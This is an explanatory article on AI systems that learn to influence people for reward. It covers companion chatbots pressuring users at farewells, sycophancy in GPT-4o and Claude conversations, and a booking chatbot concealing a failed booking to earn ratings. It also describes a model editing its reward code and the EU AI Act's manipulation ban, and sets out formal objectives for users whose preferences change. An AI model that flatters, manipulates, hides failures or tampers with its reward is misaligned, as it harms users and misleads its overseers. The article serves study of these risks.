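| Hints at something left to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

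All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one did. The hint made people curious, and the more forceful replies often led people to stay and object; enjoyment did not explain the effect. In about three-quarters of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the user said again that they wanted to leave, and many people were just being polite to the chatbot.

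A company that rewarded its chatbot only for getting further messages would favour all five tactics. If it also penalised replies that made people want to leave the app, it would discourage the clinging and the arm-grabbing but still favour the hint, which kept people longest. Participants recognised the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it did not significantly raise their intention to quit.

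A third experiment found the hint equally effective after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so it works without a long attachment. The experiments measured how one message affects a single departure, and none followed people over weeks of use. All participants were paid to take part.

This evidence does not show whether the apps' replies came from optimising the model, from instructions that developers wrote, or from a side effect of fine-tuning, and De Freitas and colleagues leave the question open. All five apps that used pressure earn more when people stay longer, and the researchers take the contrast with Flourish as a sign that a company's aims matter. A chatbot that plays romantic characters might also copy clinging behaviour from fiction without being rewarded for it.

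The result for Chai is evidence against inferring a chatbot's reward directly from its behaviour. Chai is the only company in the audit known to have rewarded its chatbot for continued conversation, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells of the five. Its system may have changed in the two years between the paper and the audit, and the audit tested Chai through a programming interface but used popular characters on three of the other apps. Still, Chai's result would be surprising if engagement rewards were the main cause of manipulative farewells.

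### Whether people approve of replies that harm them

A chatbot trained on ratings will learn harmful influence only if the people it affects rate that influence well, or at least no worse than the alternative. Recent experiments on advice suggest that they often do. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found the harms named in its title when it compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that was not. Participants rated the sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality, both in hypothetical situations and in live conversations, and had more confidence in the sycophantic chatbot's ability and integrity.

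A 9% difference in ratings is modest, but training on even a slight preference for agreement can make a chatbot agree every time. Higher trust could also make the next piece of bad advice more persuasive, although these ratings don't show how long the trust lasts.

Anthropic has looked for related harms in conversations with its own chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, without people reading them individually. They looked for three ways a conversation could disempower someone: distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their value judgements with the chatbot's, or leading them to act against their own values.

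The researchers mainly measured the potential for these harms, because a transcript rarely shows what a person values or does afterwards. The most common severe potential was for distorting beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution or told people that they really were prophets. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

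To find out how users judged such conversations, Sharma and colleagues classified a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The pattern held across subject areas, so it isn't just a result of users rating personal conversations generously.

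The researchers also looked separately at conversations that showed signs of actual harm. When users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, their ratings were still above average, and most of them kept those beliefs. When users had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it, ratings were well below average. This second result is partly due to the method, which used expressions of regret to help identify those cases. It still suggests that thumbs ratings can reflect harm when users notice it before they rate, whereas users who still believe something false have no reason to give a low rating.

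The ratings are imperfect evidence about training, because each covers a whole conversation and they come only from people who chose to press a button. People who ask a chatbot to confirm their suspicions may also be generous raters who would have liked a more careful answer too. The advice experiments help with this last problem, because the researchers decided which kind of chatbot each participant rated. Sharma and colleagues also point out that a preference for such conversations could reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else, which is not always harmful.

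The last part of their study tested a preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that might lead a chatbot to give disempowering replies, and kept the 360 that most often produced such replies in a trial. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then answered each of these 32 times, and the preference model chose from increasingly large sets of the answers. If it favoured disempowering replies, their share among its choices should have risen as the sets grew, but it stayed roughly the same.

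The preference model did not reproduce the bias in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which is reassuring about one possible cause. But a model that neither rewards nor penalises a behaviour does not counteract another signal that rewards it. If a company added users' ratings to a preference model like this one, the ratings could determine whether the behaviour is rewarded, even with a small weight.

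Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations rated by users, potentially disempowering ones became more common during 2025, with a sharp rise around June. Anthropic had released new models shortly before then, but the overall increase was gradual. The mix of users giving feedback may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss their problems with Claude. The researchers do not attribute the trend to any model or training method.

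### Separating the reward from other causes

In the laboratory studies of chatbots, researchers controlled the training, so they could show that training on approval caused manipulation. However, they used language models in place of real users. These deployed systems have real users and real rewards, but nobody has published a controlled test of which part of the training produced the behaviour.

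| System | What researchers or the company observed | Where the behaviour came from |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Flattery and encouragement of harmful impulses | Probably learned from reward in part, according to OpenAI; other changes came at the same time |
| Chai, 2023 | Longer conversations and higher retention | Selection by an engagement reward; the content of the replies is unknown |
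| Companion apps, 2025 | Emotional pressure at farewells | Unexplained; a prompt, training or imitation could each be responsible |
| Claude, 2024–2025 | Confirmation of false beliefs, which users rated highly | Unexplained; the ratings show approval, not what training rewarded |

OpenAI's quick repair doesn't show whether GPT-4o's sycophancy came from training. The new system prompt reduced it, but instructions can suppress a behaviour learned in training as well as introduce one that training never rewarded. A proper test would be to retrain the April model in eight versions, covering every combination of the thumbs signal, the memory changes and the fresher data. Comparing them would show whether the thumbs signal was enough to cause the sycophancy by itself or did so only in combination with the other changes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams examined what went into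 HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, but the company has not released such a comparison.

Chai's researchers compared the same companion chatbot with and without an engagement reward but did not study what it wrote. De Freitas and colleagues studied how companion chatbots replied when users said goodbye, but could not vary the reward. A company could combine these methods by sending the same farewells to versions of its chatbot with and without the reward, giving both identical instructions, and counting how often each tried to make the user stay.

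## How influencing people differs from ordinary specification gaming

The robot arm that flipped a brick and the chatbot that flattered its users both earned reward without doing what their designers wanted. The arm's designers could see the mistake by looking at the upturned brick, but the chatbot's engineers at OpenAI had test results showing that people liked the flattery. The table compares these two cases with the others. Its entries on whether people later objected are partly guesswork, because few researchers went back to ask them.

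| Case | What the reward measures | What the system influences | Would the people concerned object afterwards? | Learned, designed or hypothesised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm and bricks | Height of a brick's bottom face | Only the brick | Yes | Learned |
| Simulated hand | Evaluators' choices between clips | A rater's beliefs | Yes, after seeing another angle | Learned |
| Grid of rocks and diamonds | Objects in the goal area, weighted by changeable settings | The reward code | Yes | Hypothesised: the best policy in an invented world |
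| Language model with access to its own code | A score that the code computes | The reward code | Yes | Learned, after training on easier ways to cheat |
| Traffic router | Short trips | Drivers' destinations and later their tastes | Perhaps not, if their tastes have changed | Hypothesised |
| Recommender for tourists in Andorra | Predicted preferences, within a congestion limit | Tourists' destinations | Some might | Designed and tested in simulation |
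| Simulated political feed | Clicks | A user's tastes | Unknown | Learned, from users who follow a hand-written rule |
| X's feed in 2023 | Predicted reactions | Users' opinions and the accounts they follow | Unclear; they kept following the new accounts | Possibly a side effect |
| Booking chatbot | Simulated users' ratings | A rater's beliefs | Yes, on arrival | Learned |
| Therapy chatbot | Simulated users' ratings | Decisions about a harmful habit | Probably, once the habit does damage | Learned |
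| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Several signals, including thumbs ratings | Users' beliefs about themselves and their ideas | Some would; those who still believed the flattery would not | Probably learned in part |
| Companion apps at farewells | Unknown for most apps | Feelings about leaving | Many test participants did | Unexplained |

The answers are clearest where the system affected a brick, a program or a belief that someone can check, and least clear where it may have changed what people like. Only the simulated political feed was shown to have learned to change users' tastes because doing so increased its reward.

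### Two classifications

Krakovna and colleagues treat tampering as one kind of specification gaming. They use "task specification" broadly, to include the training environment as well as the reward, so an agent can exploit a false assumption about either. A simulated robot meant to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting its designers' assumptions about the simulator's physics. A router that changes drivers' preferences would exploit the assumption that a system cannot affect its own specification.

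Everitt and colleagues do not count merely gaming a reward function as tampering. In the racing game *Coast Runners*, for example, a boat went round in circles hitting the same green blocks for points instead of finishing the race. This was gaming rather than tampering because the boat did not change the scoring rule or give it false information.

Krakovna, Everitt and Ramana Kumar worked on both papers, and most of the disagreement comes from two different uses of the word "gaming". Specification gaming covers every kind of unintended reward, including reward from tampering, while gaming a reward function means exploiting a fixed rule without changing it.

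The distinction is less clear when an agent interferes with the reward's inputs. Everitt and colleagues count this as tampering, but they also call it "a specific variety of gaming", because the agent leaves the rule intact and feeds it false information. The simulated hand fits both descriptions. The evaluators' idea of a good grasp never changed, but the hand's position made it look as if it was grasping when it was only hovering. Persuading them that hovering was as good as grasping would have changed the rule itself.

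### What a decision model leaves out

The standard model in reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. Everitt and colleagues point out that this model doesn't contain enough information to determine whether an agent has tampered with its reward function.

Their grid of rocks and diamonds shows why. Let $s$ be the positions of the objects and $\theta$ the settings that determine what each object is worth. An analyst can combine them into a single state $x = (s, \theta)$ and define

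$$\tilde{R}(x) = R(s; \theta)$$

This function never changes. With the diamond and both rocks in the goal area, the state earns −1 + 2 = 1 if the diamond counts −1, and 1 + 2 = 3 if it counts +1. Flipping the setting moves the agent from a state worth 1 to one worth 3. In the model, this looks no different from pushing an object to a better place.

The analyst has to specify that $\theta$ is the reward function and that the positions are the world before calling the flip tampering. Even then, a change in $\theta$ doesn't prove tampering, because the user also changes $\theta$ when correcting the agent. The designers intend diamonds to count +1, and the diamond setting ends up at that value whether the agent visits the user or steps on the tile that flips it. Only stepping on the tile is tampering, because the designers allow the user to make the correction but forbid the agent to make it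 alone.

Designers need a similar rule for how a robot may change what its camera records. The robot can turn its head or tape a picture to the lens, and in both cases the camera accurately records what is in front of it. Everitt and colleagues call it tampering when the agent changes the relation between the task and the reward's inputs more than the designers intended to allow.

The designers of a news feed would have to make the same decisions about people. They would have to say whether a reader's interests belong to the reward process or, as Kasirzadeh and Evans argue, to the world in which the system acts, and which influences on those interests they allow. An article about a local election can change what a reader clicks on next, and so can one written to frighten them, but few people would want a feed that avoided both.

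Identifying ordinary specification gaming takes less information than identifying tampering, though both depend on what the designers wanted. The 37th move by the Go program AlphaGo in a game against the champion Lee Sedol surprised experts and helped it win. Krakovna and colleagues place that move and the flipped brick at opposite ends of a spectrum of unexpected solutions, and say there is no objective way to distinguish between them. Designers can still identify gaming by comparing the outcome with the one they intended. To identify tampering, they also need a boundary around the reward process and a list of permitted influences.

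### Asking people what they meant

If it's unclear whether an upturned brick counts as success, we can ask the people who set the task, and the arm has no influence on their answer. In the restaurant example, asking the driver can't settle whether the app succeeded, because the app has influenced the driver's answer. After months of nudging, the driver sincerely prefers restaurant B, as might someone who had simply discovered it through the app.

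Specifying the reward more fully helps more against ordinary specification gaming than against influence on people. It stops the arm from earning reward by flipping the brick. The designers of a feed could similarly reward it for users' reported satisfaction instead of clicks. The feed would then gain less from promoting articles that disappoint people, but it could still gain by making people easier to satisfy.

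Platforms are increasingly interested in long-term measures, which were originally used partly to reduce clickbait. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) find this ironic because a longer horizon also gives a system more opportunity to change people gradually, which is harder to detect.

An incentive to influence people can also appear without any change to the reward. Carroll and colleagues note that a system with little power over people is unlikely to gain by changing them, because the change would be impossible or too difficult. Suppose a feed would gain 5 clicks by changing a user's tastes, but would first lose 8 by showing unpopular posts, for a net loss of 3. A more persuasive version that lost only 2 clicks while making the same change would gain 3 overall, with the same reward and the same users. Better algorithms are also more likely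 to find loopholes in an ordinary task. Engineers can look for those loopholes in the reward and the task, but the incentive to influence people also depends on how easily people change.

Some kinds of influence on people are fairly easy to correct. The simulated hand misled its evaluators about a fact, and better depth cues were enough to correct their mistake. Changed tastes are harder to correct because people may never discover anything that contradicts them.

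### Clickbait, flattery, a lie and a true suggestion

A clickbait headline gives the reader a false belief about the article. This can be called gaming, because a click is a poor measure of interest, or tampering with the reward's inputs, because the false belief led to the click. In practice it behaves more like gaming, because readers object once they have seen the article, and clickbait is much less effective when the reward counts what they do after clicking. Carroll and colleagues think it plausible that some recommenders learned to promote clickbait and angry posts for the immediate reward, although the supply of such posts and the workings of social networks probably contributed. Platforms have had to demote these posts deliberately.

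A chatbot that reports a failed hotel booking as successful distorts the information behind the user's rating without changing their tastes. The user still wants a room, so they should give a lower rating if asked after trying to check in. Delaying the rating wouldn't work for a lie about something the user never checks.

Flattery is harder to classify because users take praise in different ways. Someone who asks for encouragement before an exam may know that the chatbot's praise is only encouragement. A novelist who asks whether a manuscript is ready for publishers may take similar praise as a serious judgement. In both cases, flattery that wins a single thumbs-up exploits an existing liking for praise, so it is feedback gaming in Williams and colleagues' sense. It becomes tampering in a stronger sense if months of it make the novelist unwilling to listen to criticism. Rejections from publishers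 might correct the novelist's opinion of the manuscript, but the novelist might still resist criticism and go on defending the chatbot.

A router's suggestion of a nearer restaurant can be true and still be manipulative. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a person who tells someone about recent plane crashes to keep them off a plane. Judging the router therefore requires looking at what it leaves out as well as what it shows. Suppose it has ten true and relevant facts, five in favour of each restaurant, and shows only the five that favour the nearer one. Drivers will overrate that restaurant even though the router has told them nothing false. Researchers could test for this by finding cases in which a true and useful suggestion would lengthen the trip, and checking whether the router ever makes it.

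### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues organise the competing definitions of manipulation around four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. Such an incentive doesn't guarantee manipulation, and a system with random settings could manipulate someone by luck without one. A chatbot can also learn manipulative behaviour by imitating the novels in its training data, so an analyst has to examine the whole training process and not only the stated objective.

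Carroll and colleagues use a deliberately modest definition of intent, in which a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about the system's mind or moral status, and they hold its designers responsible for its safety either way. The definition is meant to separate systematic behaviour from accidents. A recommender that tries posts at random while learning might happen to show an anxious user a post that worsens their anxiety, but it would be odd to call that manipulation.

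Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. According to Carroll and colleagues, influence that a person knows about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. The definitions leave open whether the person must know how the system chooses its outputs, how its developers trained it, or simply that it exists.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, consider covertness a good proxy for manipulation but warn against linking the two too closely. The companion chatbot's hint that it had something left to say supports the warning. The hint kept participants talking even though they recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Persuasion doesn't describe this well because participants hadn't agreed to the pressure, and coercion doesn't because they were free to leave.

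On one definition, an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. Comparing people with how they were at the start would treat everything they learned as damage, yet a program that chooses maths exercises for pupils would be useless if it didn't change what they believe. Some researchers therefore try to estimate how people would have changed without the system. Even then, people disagree about which changes are harmful. For example, changing the default on organ donor forms greatly increases registrations because people tend to leave the default in place. Some consider this beneficial, while others consider it an affront to people's autonomy.

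Carroll and colleagues don't settle on a single definition. The strictest would combine all four features, so that a system manipulates someone if it has an incentive to influence them, does so systematically because of the effect on its objective, does so without their awareness, and leaves them worse off. The booking chatbot comes close to meeting this definition. Hiding the failure raised its ratings, it learned to do so, users couldn't see the error message, and they ended up without a booking. It remains uncertain whether the chatbot planned this in any useful sense. For the hypothetical router, the main uncertainty is whether the driver is worse off, which depends on whether one judges the meal by the driver's old tastes or new ones.

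Other definitions leave out some of these features. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) counts any covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, without requiring harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. This test is hard to apply to the driver who has grown fond of the nearer restaurant, because the driver endorses the new preference and may have heard only true statements.

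### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

An influential account in philosophy identifies manipulation by the intention to trick someone into a faulty belief, desire or emotion. On this view, a chatbot without intentions cannot manipulate anyone, just as a misleading road sign cannot, though the person who put up the sign may have manipulated drivers. If nobody meant to mislead the drivers, they may have been harmed but were not manipulated. This view keeps attention on the people who can be held responsible for what happened.

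*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that a definition of manipulation that requires an intention to trick someone misses manipulative behaviour that emerges from a system's automatic operation. One example is a therapy chatbot that learned to target gullible users without being instructed to. Most people would call a human therapist who did this manipulative without first asking what the therapist intended.

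A middle position is that people can attribute intention to a system indirectly. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests basing it on the designers' or user's aims, the product's purpose, or the effects that someone could have foreseen, as in the law of negligence. Carroll and colleagues cite a similar view of human manipulation, in which a manipulator need only have an aim and be reckless about how they achieve it. Financial regulators already disagree about whether market manipulation has to be intentional, with the United States requiring intent and the United Kingdom not.

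The modest notion of intent is probably enough for preventing harm, because researchers can test for it. One way is to check whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Kasirzadeh and Evans's comparison with users whose interests never change is a test of this kind. If a provocative feed stops provoking people after being retrained on such users, its effect on users must have helped shape the original behaviour, whether or not the feed has anything like a human intention. The result would not establish who is to blame, which depends on what the company knew and could have done.

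### The European Union's rule on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative systems. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, as the German regulator's page Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* notes. It has four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
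3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The result causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

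In the AI Act's ban on manipulation, the word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must intend the manipulation, but the word "effect" suggests otherwise. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (February 2025 version) favour the broader reading. Under them, the ban covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, for example because the training data contained many manipulative techniques or because the system gamed human feedback. The research they cite on gaming includes Anthropic's experiment with the model that edited its reward code. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also concludes that the ban applies without an intention to manipulate. However, the guidelines are not binding. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence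 (AI) practices* (2025) acknowledges that the final interpretation belongs to the EU's Court of Justice.

The guidelines exempt manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the company has taken appropriate precautions against likely significant harm. This resembles the distinction between accidents and systematic behaviour in Carroll and colleagues' account, but the exemption also depends on the company's conduct. One example in the guidelines is a wellbeing chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise without rest or water. If the company could reasonably have expected some users to follow this advice and suffer serious harm, and took no adequate precautions, the ban applies even though the company meant to improve their health.

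In a case like GPT-4o's, much would depend on what the company could have foreseen. A regulator might point out that researchers had written about sycophancy for years and that some of OpenAI's testers had found the update slightly off. OpenAI might reply that its tests had shown no serious danger and that it withdrew the update within days. The regulator would also have to show a plausible link between the flattery and significantly harmful decisions.

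The EU ban on manipulative AI does not cover lawful persuasion, which the European Commission describes as open about its aims, accurate, and respectful of people's freedom to choose. Its example is personalised recommendations that use transparent algorithms and let users control their preferences. These controls would protect users less if the feed had already changed their preferences. But the wording of the ban may help, because it compares a person's decision with the one they would otherwise have made. A company could not defend itself merely by showing that the person now approves of the decision.

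The requirement of significant harm still excludes much of the gradual influence that worries researchers. Sending a driver to a slightly worse restaurant or making someone a little fonder of political posts would not qualify. The guidelines list the number of people affected as a factor, but also require the effect on individuals to be material and significant in each case. A feed that very slightly changed the tastes of 100 million people would therefore probably not break this rule. EU consumer law has no such threshold, but it covers commercial practices that affect what consumers buy, and a feed can change people's political tastes without selling them anything.

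## Whose preferences should count when the system can change them

After months of nudging by the hypothetical router, the driver prefers the nearer restaurant. The router has served the driver well if we judge by the new preferences, but badly if we judge by the old ones. In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues modelled this conflict mathematically and compared eight rules for deciding which preferences a system should serve. They found that every rule either rewards some influence that people might reasonably object to or leaves the system unable to do much good.

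### A person whose reward function changes

The usual decision model has a single, fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a variable $\theta$ for the person's state of mind, so that an action $a$ can change both the world $s$ and the person:

$$(s_t, \theta_t) \;\xrightarrow{\;a_t\;}\; (s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1})$$

Each state of mind has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so a person can score the same event differently in different states. In one state, they can also score events that would happen while they are in another. For example, someone sober can object today to a drink they would gladly accept tomorrow night.

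Carroll and colleagues' variable for a person's reward function covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, because current methods of learning a reward function from feedback mix them together. On this definition, people who turn down a second breakfast because they are full may have a new reward function, which the researchers admit is an odd way to put it. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that models of behaviour work better if they assume that tastes stay the same. But leaving changes in preferences out of the model doesn't stop training from rewarding an AI system for causing them.

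To say that a system influenced someone, an analyst has to compare that person with how they would otherwise have developed. Carroll and colleagues use a policy of doing nothing as the baseline. A policy influences the person if

$$P(\theta_0, \theta_1, \ldots \mid \text{policy}) \neq P(\theta_0, \theta_1, \ldots \mid \text{doing nothing})$$

A policy influences users' preferences if it makes some course of preference development more or less likely than it would have been without the system. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it has this effect. This definition includes influence that is only a side effect, which Everitt and colleagues' definition of control incentives excludes.

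"Doing nothing" is hard to define for a news feed. Researchers have used a newest-first feed, random posts and no platform at all as baselines, and whether a feed looks influential or harmless can depend on which baseline they choose.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his usual self. Bob's usual self rates being shown the theories at −100 and the system doing nothing at +10, while as a conspiracy theorist he rates the same two actions at +100 and −100 respectively.

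Suppose the system's reward at each step is the score Bob gives at that moment. The first exposure earns −100 and each later one earns +100, while leaving Bob alone earns 10 per step. Exposure earns less in total over one step (−100 against 10) or two (0 against 20), but more over three (100 against 30), and its lead grows by 90 with every step after that.

The two versions of Bob disagree about the whole three-step sequence:

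| Policy | Scored by the usual Bob | Scored by the conspiracy theorist | Scored by Bob as he is at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show the theories | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Show them every time | −300 | 300 | 100 |

No policy is best for both versions of Bob. The usual Bob never wants to see the theories, even if he were to start believing them, while the conspiracy theorist always does. An analyst can treat Bob's state of mind as part of the state of the world, as with the settings in the grid of rocks and diamonds, but must still choose which Bob's scores to use before writing a single reward function for the combined state.

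The eight objectives decide this in different ways.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Similar practice | Best policy for Bob over three steps or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each step | Recommenders rewarded for engagement over time | Always show the theories |
| Final | The person at the end | Raters judging a finished clip or response | Always show them |
| Initial | The person at the start | A reward model learned once, then used for long conversations | Never show them, unless he starts as a believer |
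| Natural-shift | The person as they would have become without the system | Estimating how a recommender's users would have changed anyway | Never show them |
| Constrained | The person at each step, with any influence forbidden | None; a new proposal | Never show them |
| Myopic | The person now, for one step only | Most recommenders; chatbots trained one response at a time | Never show them, unless he already believes |
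| Privileged | One version that the designers choose | Correcting people's feedback for biases | Depends on the chosen version |
| Accepted by every version | Everyone the person could become | None; a new proposal | Never show them |

These objectives match existing practice only approximately. Ordinary chatbot training resembles the final objective if each word is a step, since the rater judges after the last word, and the myopic objective if each response is a step. But a reward model usually blends the judgements of many people in many moods. Carroll and colleagues regard such a blend as a privileged version that nobody deliberately chose.

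Under several objectives, the system would not change Bob's preferences, so his case makes those objectives look better than they are. Their faults appear with people who might benefit from a change in their preferences, such as pupils and patients.

### How people feel at the time

In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. The case for obeying her is that she will live with the decision, and that refusing overrules an adult's choice about her own dinner.

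The real-time objective scores each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment, then adds the scores together, so a system can gain by changing the person into someone who gives higher scores. It may even do something that every version of the person opposes. Suppose someone's original self gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, while the influenced self gives 25 and 20. Both selves would rather be left alone. Over three steps, leaving the person alone scores 15, but influencing them twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

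The sum assumes that both selves score on the same scale, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this is contested. The usual Bob could try to protect himself by scoring exposure at −1,000, but the conspiracy theorist could respond by raising his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop.

The myopic objective removes the gain from changing Bob so that he gives higher scores later, but a system that used it would teach badly. Suppose a pupil hates practising scales but would love the piano after a year. A system that counts only the next few minutes would let her skip the scales, and in therapy it would avoid any painful subject. The real-time objective can count her later enjoyment, but it would favour whichever taste led her to give the highest scores, which might be a taste for the tutor's praise.

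Shortening the horizon doesn't remove every incentive for influence either, since clickbait pays off at once.

### Asking people afterwards

People often understand an experience better once it is over. A pianist may later be grateful for practising scales, and a recovered gambler for treatment sessions he resented at the time. Carroll and colleagues report that the philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own later judgement.

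A system that serves the final Bob has an incentive to convert him, even if it gets only one step. A single exposure makes him a believer, and he then scores that exposure at +100, compared with the +10 his usual self would have given to inaction. For an assistant trained for Alice's eventual satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health might be easier than continuing to encourage her to eat well. She would end up sincerely satisfied, although the Alice who first asked for help might be horrified.

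The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected to Paul and Sunstein's standard because a manipulated person may approve of the manipulation. He suggested asking whether people judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. This test rules out converting Bob. It also rules out piano lessons for a child who doesn't yet see the point of them, although her later gratitude is the main argument for giving them.

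### Lock-in and the reluctant poet

If a system can easily manufacture later approval, designers might defer to the preferences the person had before the system influenced them. Alice's first request relies on this idea. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people who don't trust themselves to keep a resolution ask someone else to enforce it. Carroll and colleagues also compare the initial objective to the philosopher Derek Parfit's present-aim theory, under which people should act on their current aims without giving special weight to aims they will have later.

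The initial objective protects Bob if he isn't a conspiracy theorist when the system starts. But if he is, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he happens to lose interest, it will try to bring him back, because it still optimises for his original preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob for his preferences again every month may not help, because if the system has maintained his beliefs, he will ask for more of the same.

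Lock-in can also keep people from discovering new interests. In a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, Carroll and colleagues imagine a player who comes to enjoy whatever task she does. At first she cares only about the team's score and delivering finished plates. A robot serving her initial preferences would block her from putting an onion in a pot, even when that would help the team, because she might start to like cooking.

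A system that serves only someone's initial preferences can still have reason to change them, as an example adapted from Parfit shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. An AI assistant could motivate him, but once he is a poet he will hate it. His initial preferences are best served by getting him writing and keeping him at it, so every optimal policy turns him into someone who hates being a poet. He then scores each step of his new life at −10, and the assistant keeps encouraging him because his former self would have wanted it to. The objective sets no limit on how low those scores could go.

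One agent that Everitt and colleagues designed for the grid ignores future changes to its reward function and follows a weaker form of this objective. It would stop pushing Derek once he was unhappy, but it would still push him in the first place.

In therapy, whether it helps to train a chatbot on a patient's starting preferences depends largely on what those preferences are. Someone who comes because he wants to stop gambling would get help. But in another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Charlie begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, and a chatbot trained on his starting preferences would encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them himself.

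### What people would have wanted without the system

People's preferences change even without a system's influence, and the natural-shift objective allows for this. It scores the system by the preferences a person would have developed if the system had done nothing. Under this objective, Charlie's chatbot would stop encouraging his habits at about the time he would have questioned them anyway. Counterfactual learning, another of the designs for the grid, rests on a similar idea.

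Using the preferences Derek would have had without the assistant does not protect him. He would have remained an ambitious man who doesn't write, and an assistant following that man's preferences would make him a poet. Clickbait causes a similar problem. Readers who had never seen it would still trust the headlines and give clickbait high scores, so the objective keeps rewarding it after the real readers have become disillusioned.

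The constrained objective closes this gap by ruling out any policy that alters the course of a person's development, and it maximises their satisfaction at each step within that limit. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy left is to do nothing. A therapist would break the rule by curing a patient sooner than the patient would have recovered alone, as would a teacher whose pupil came to love a subject she would otherwise never have met.

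Both objectives also treat a person's uninfluenced preferences as a trustworthy standard. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum on adaptive preferences, which adjust to what is available. A girl in a village without a secondary school, for example, may say she doesn't want more schooling. No AI system influenced her, but the lack of a school may have strongly shaped what she wants. An online tutor that awakened her interest would be influencing her, and leaving her alone would preserve the effect of her circumstances. The same argument counts against judging an influence by whether the person is content afterwards. The router's driver may have stopped wanting the better restaurant because the app made it harder to choose.

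### Better-informed preferences

Another answer is to serve the preferences people would have if they knew more and thought more clearly. Some researchers try to correct people's feedback for known biases. Under Eliezer Yudkowsky's more ambitious proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, a system would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. An informed Alice would know what fast food does to her health, and an informed villager would know what school is like.

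Both depend on finding out what this better-informed person wants. Carroll and colleagues cite results showing that, in general, nobody can work out a person's biases and preferences from behaviour alone. A chess player who loses might be bad at chess or might want to lose. Researchers also cannot put the real person into ideal conditions and ask. Roderick Firth's philosophical account of the ideal judge, for example, requires omniscience.

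According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, relying on informed preferences deals with changes in factual belief but leaves open how to help someone whose values change even though they are well informed. For example, two teenagers with the same facts might go to a music academy and an army college, and each might leave preferring the life they had been trained for. Counting only informed preferences rules out a school that lies to its pupils, but it doesn't settle which preferences an honest school should instil.

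If the designers choose which version of a person the system should serve, they have the privileged objective, but they are also responsible for that choice. If they choose the ambitious Derek, the result is again a Derek who is reluctant to be a poet.

### Changes that every version accepts

Some philosophers doubt that a person's preferences at any one time can settle the question. Carroll and colleagues summarise Edna Ullmann-Margalit as arguing that a decision big enough to change someone also changes the standards by which they would judge it. They summarise L. A. Paul and Agnes Callard as concluding that such decisions have no rational basis. Pettigrew disagrees and proposes a weighted average of the preferences the person has at different times.

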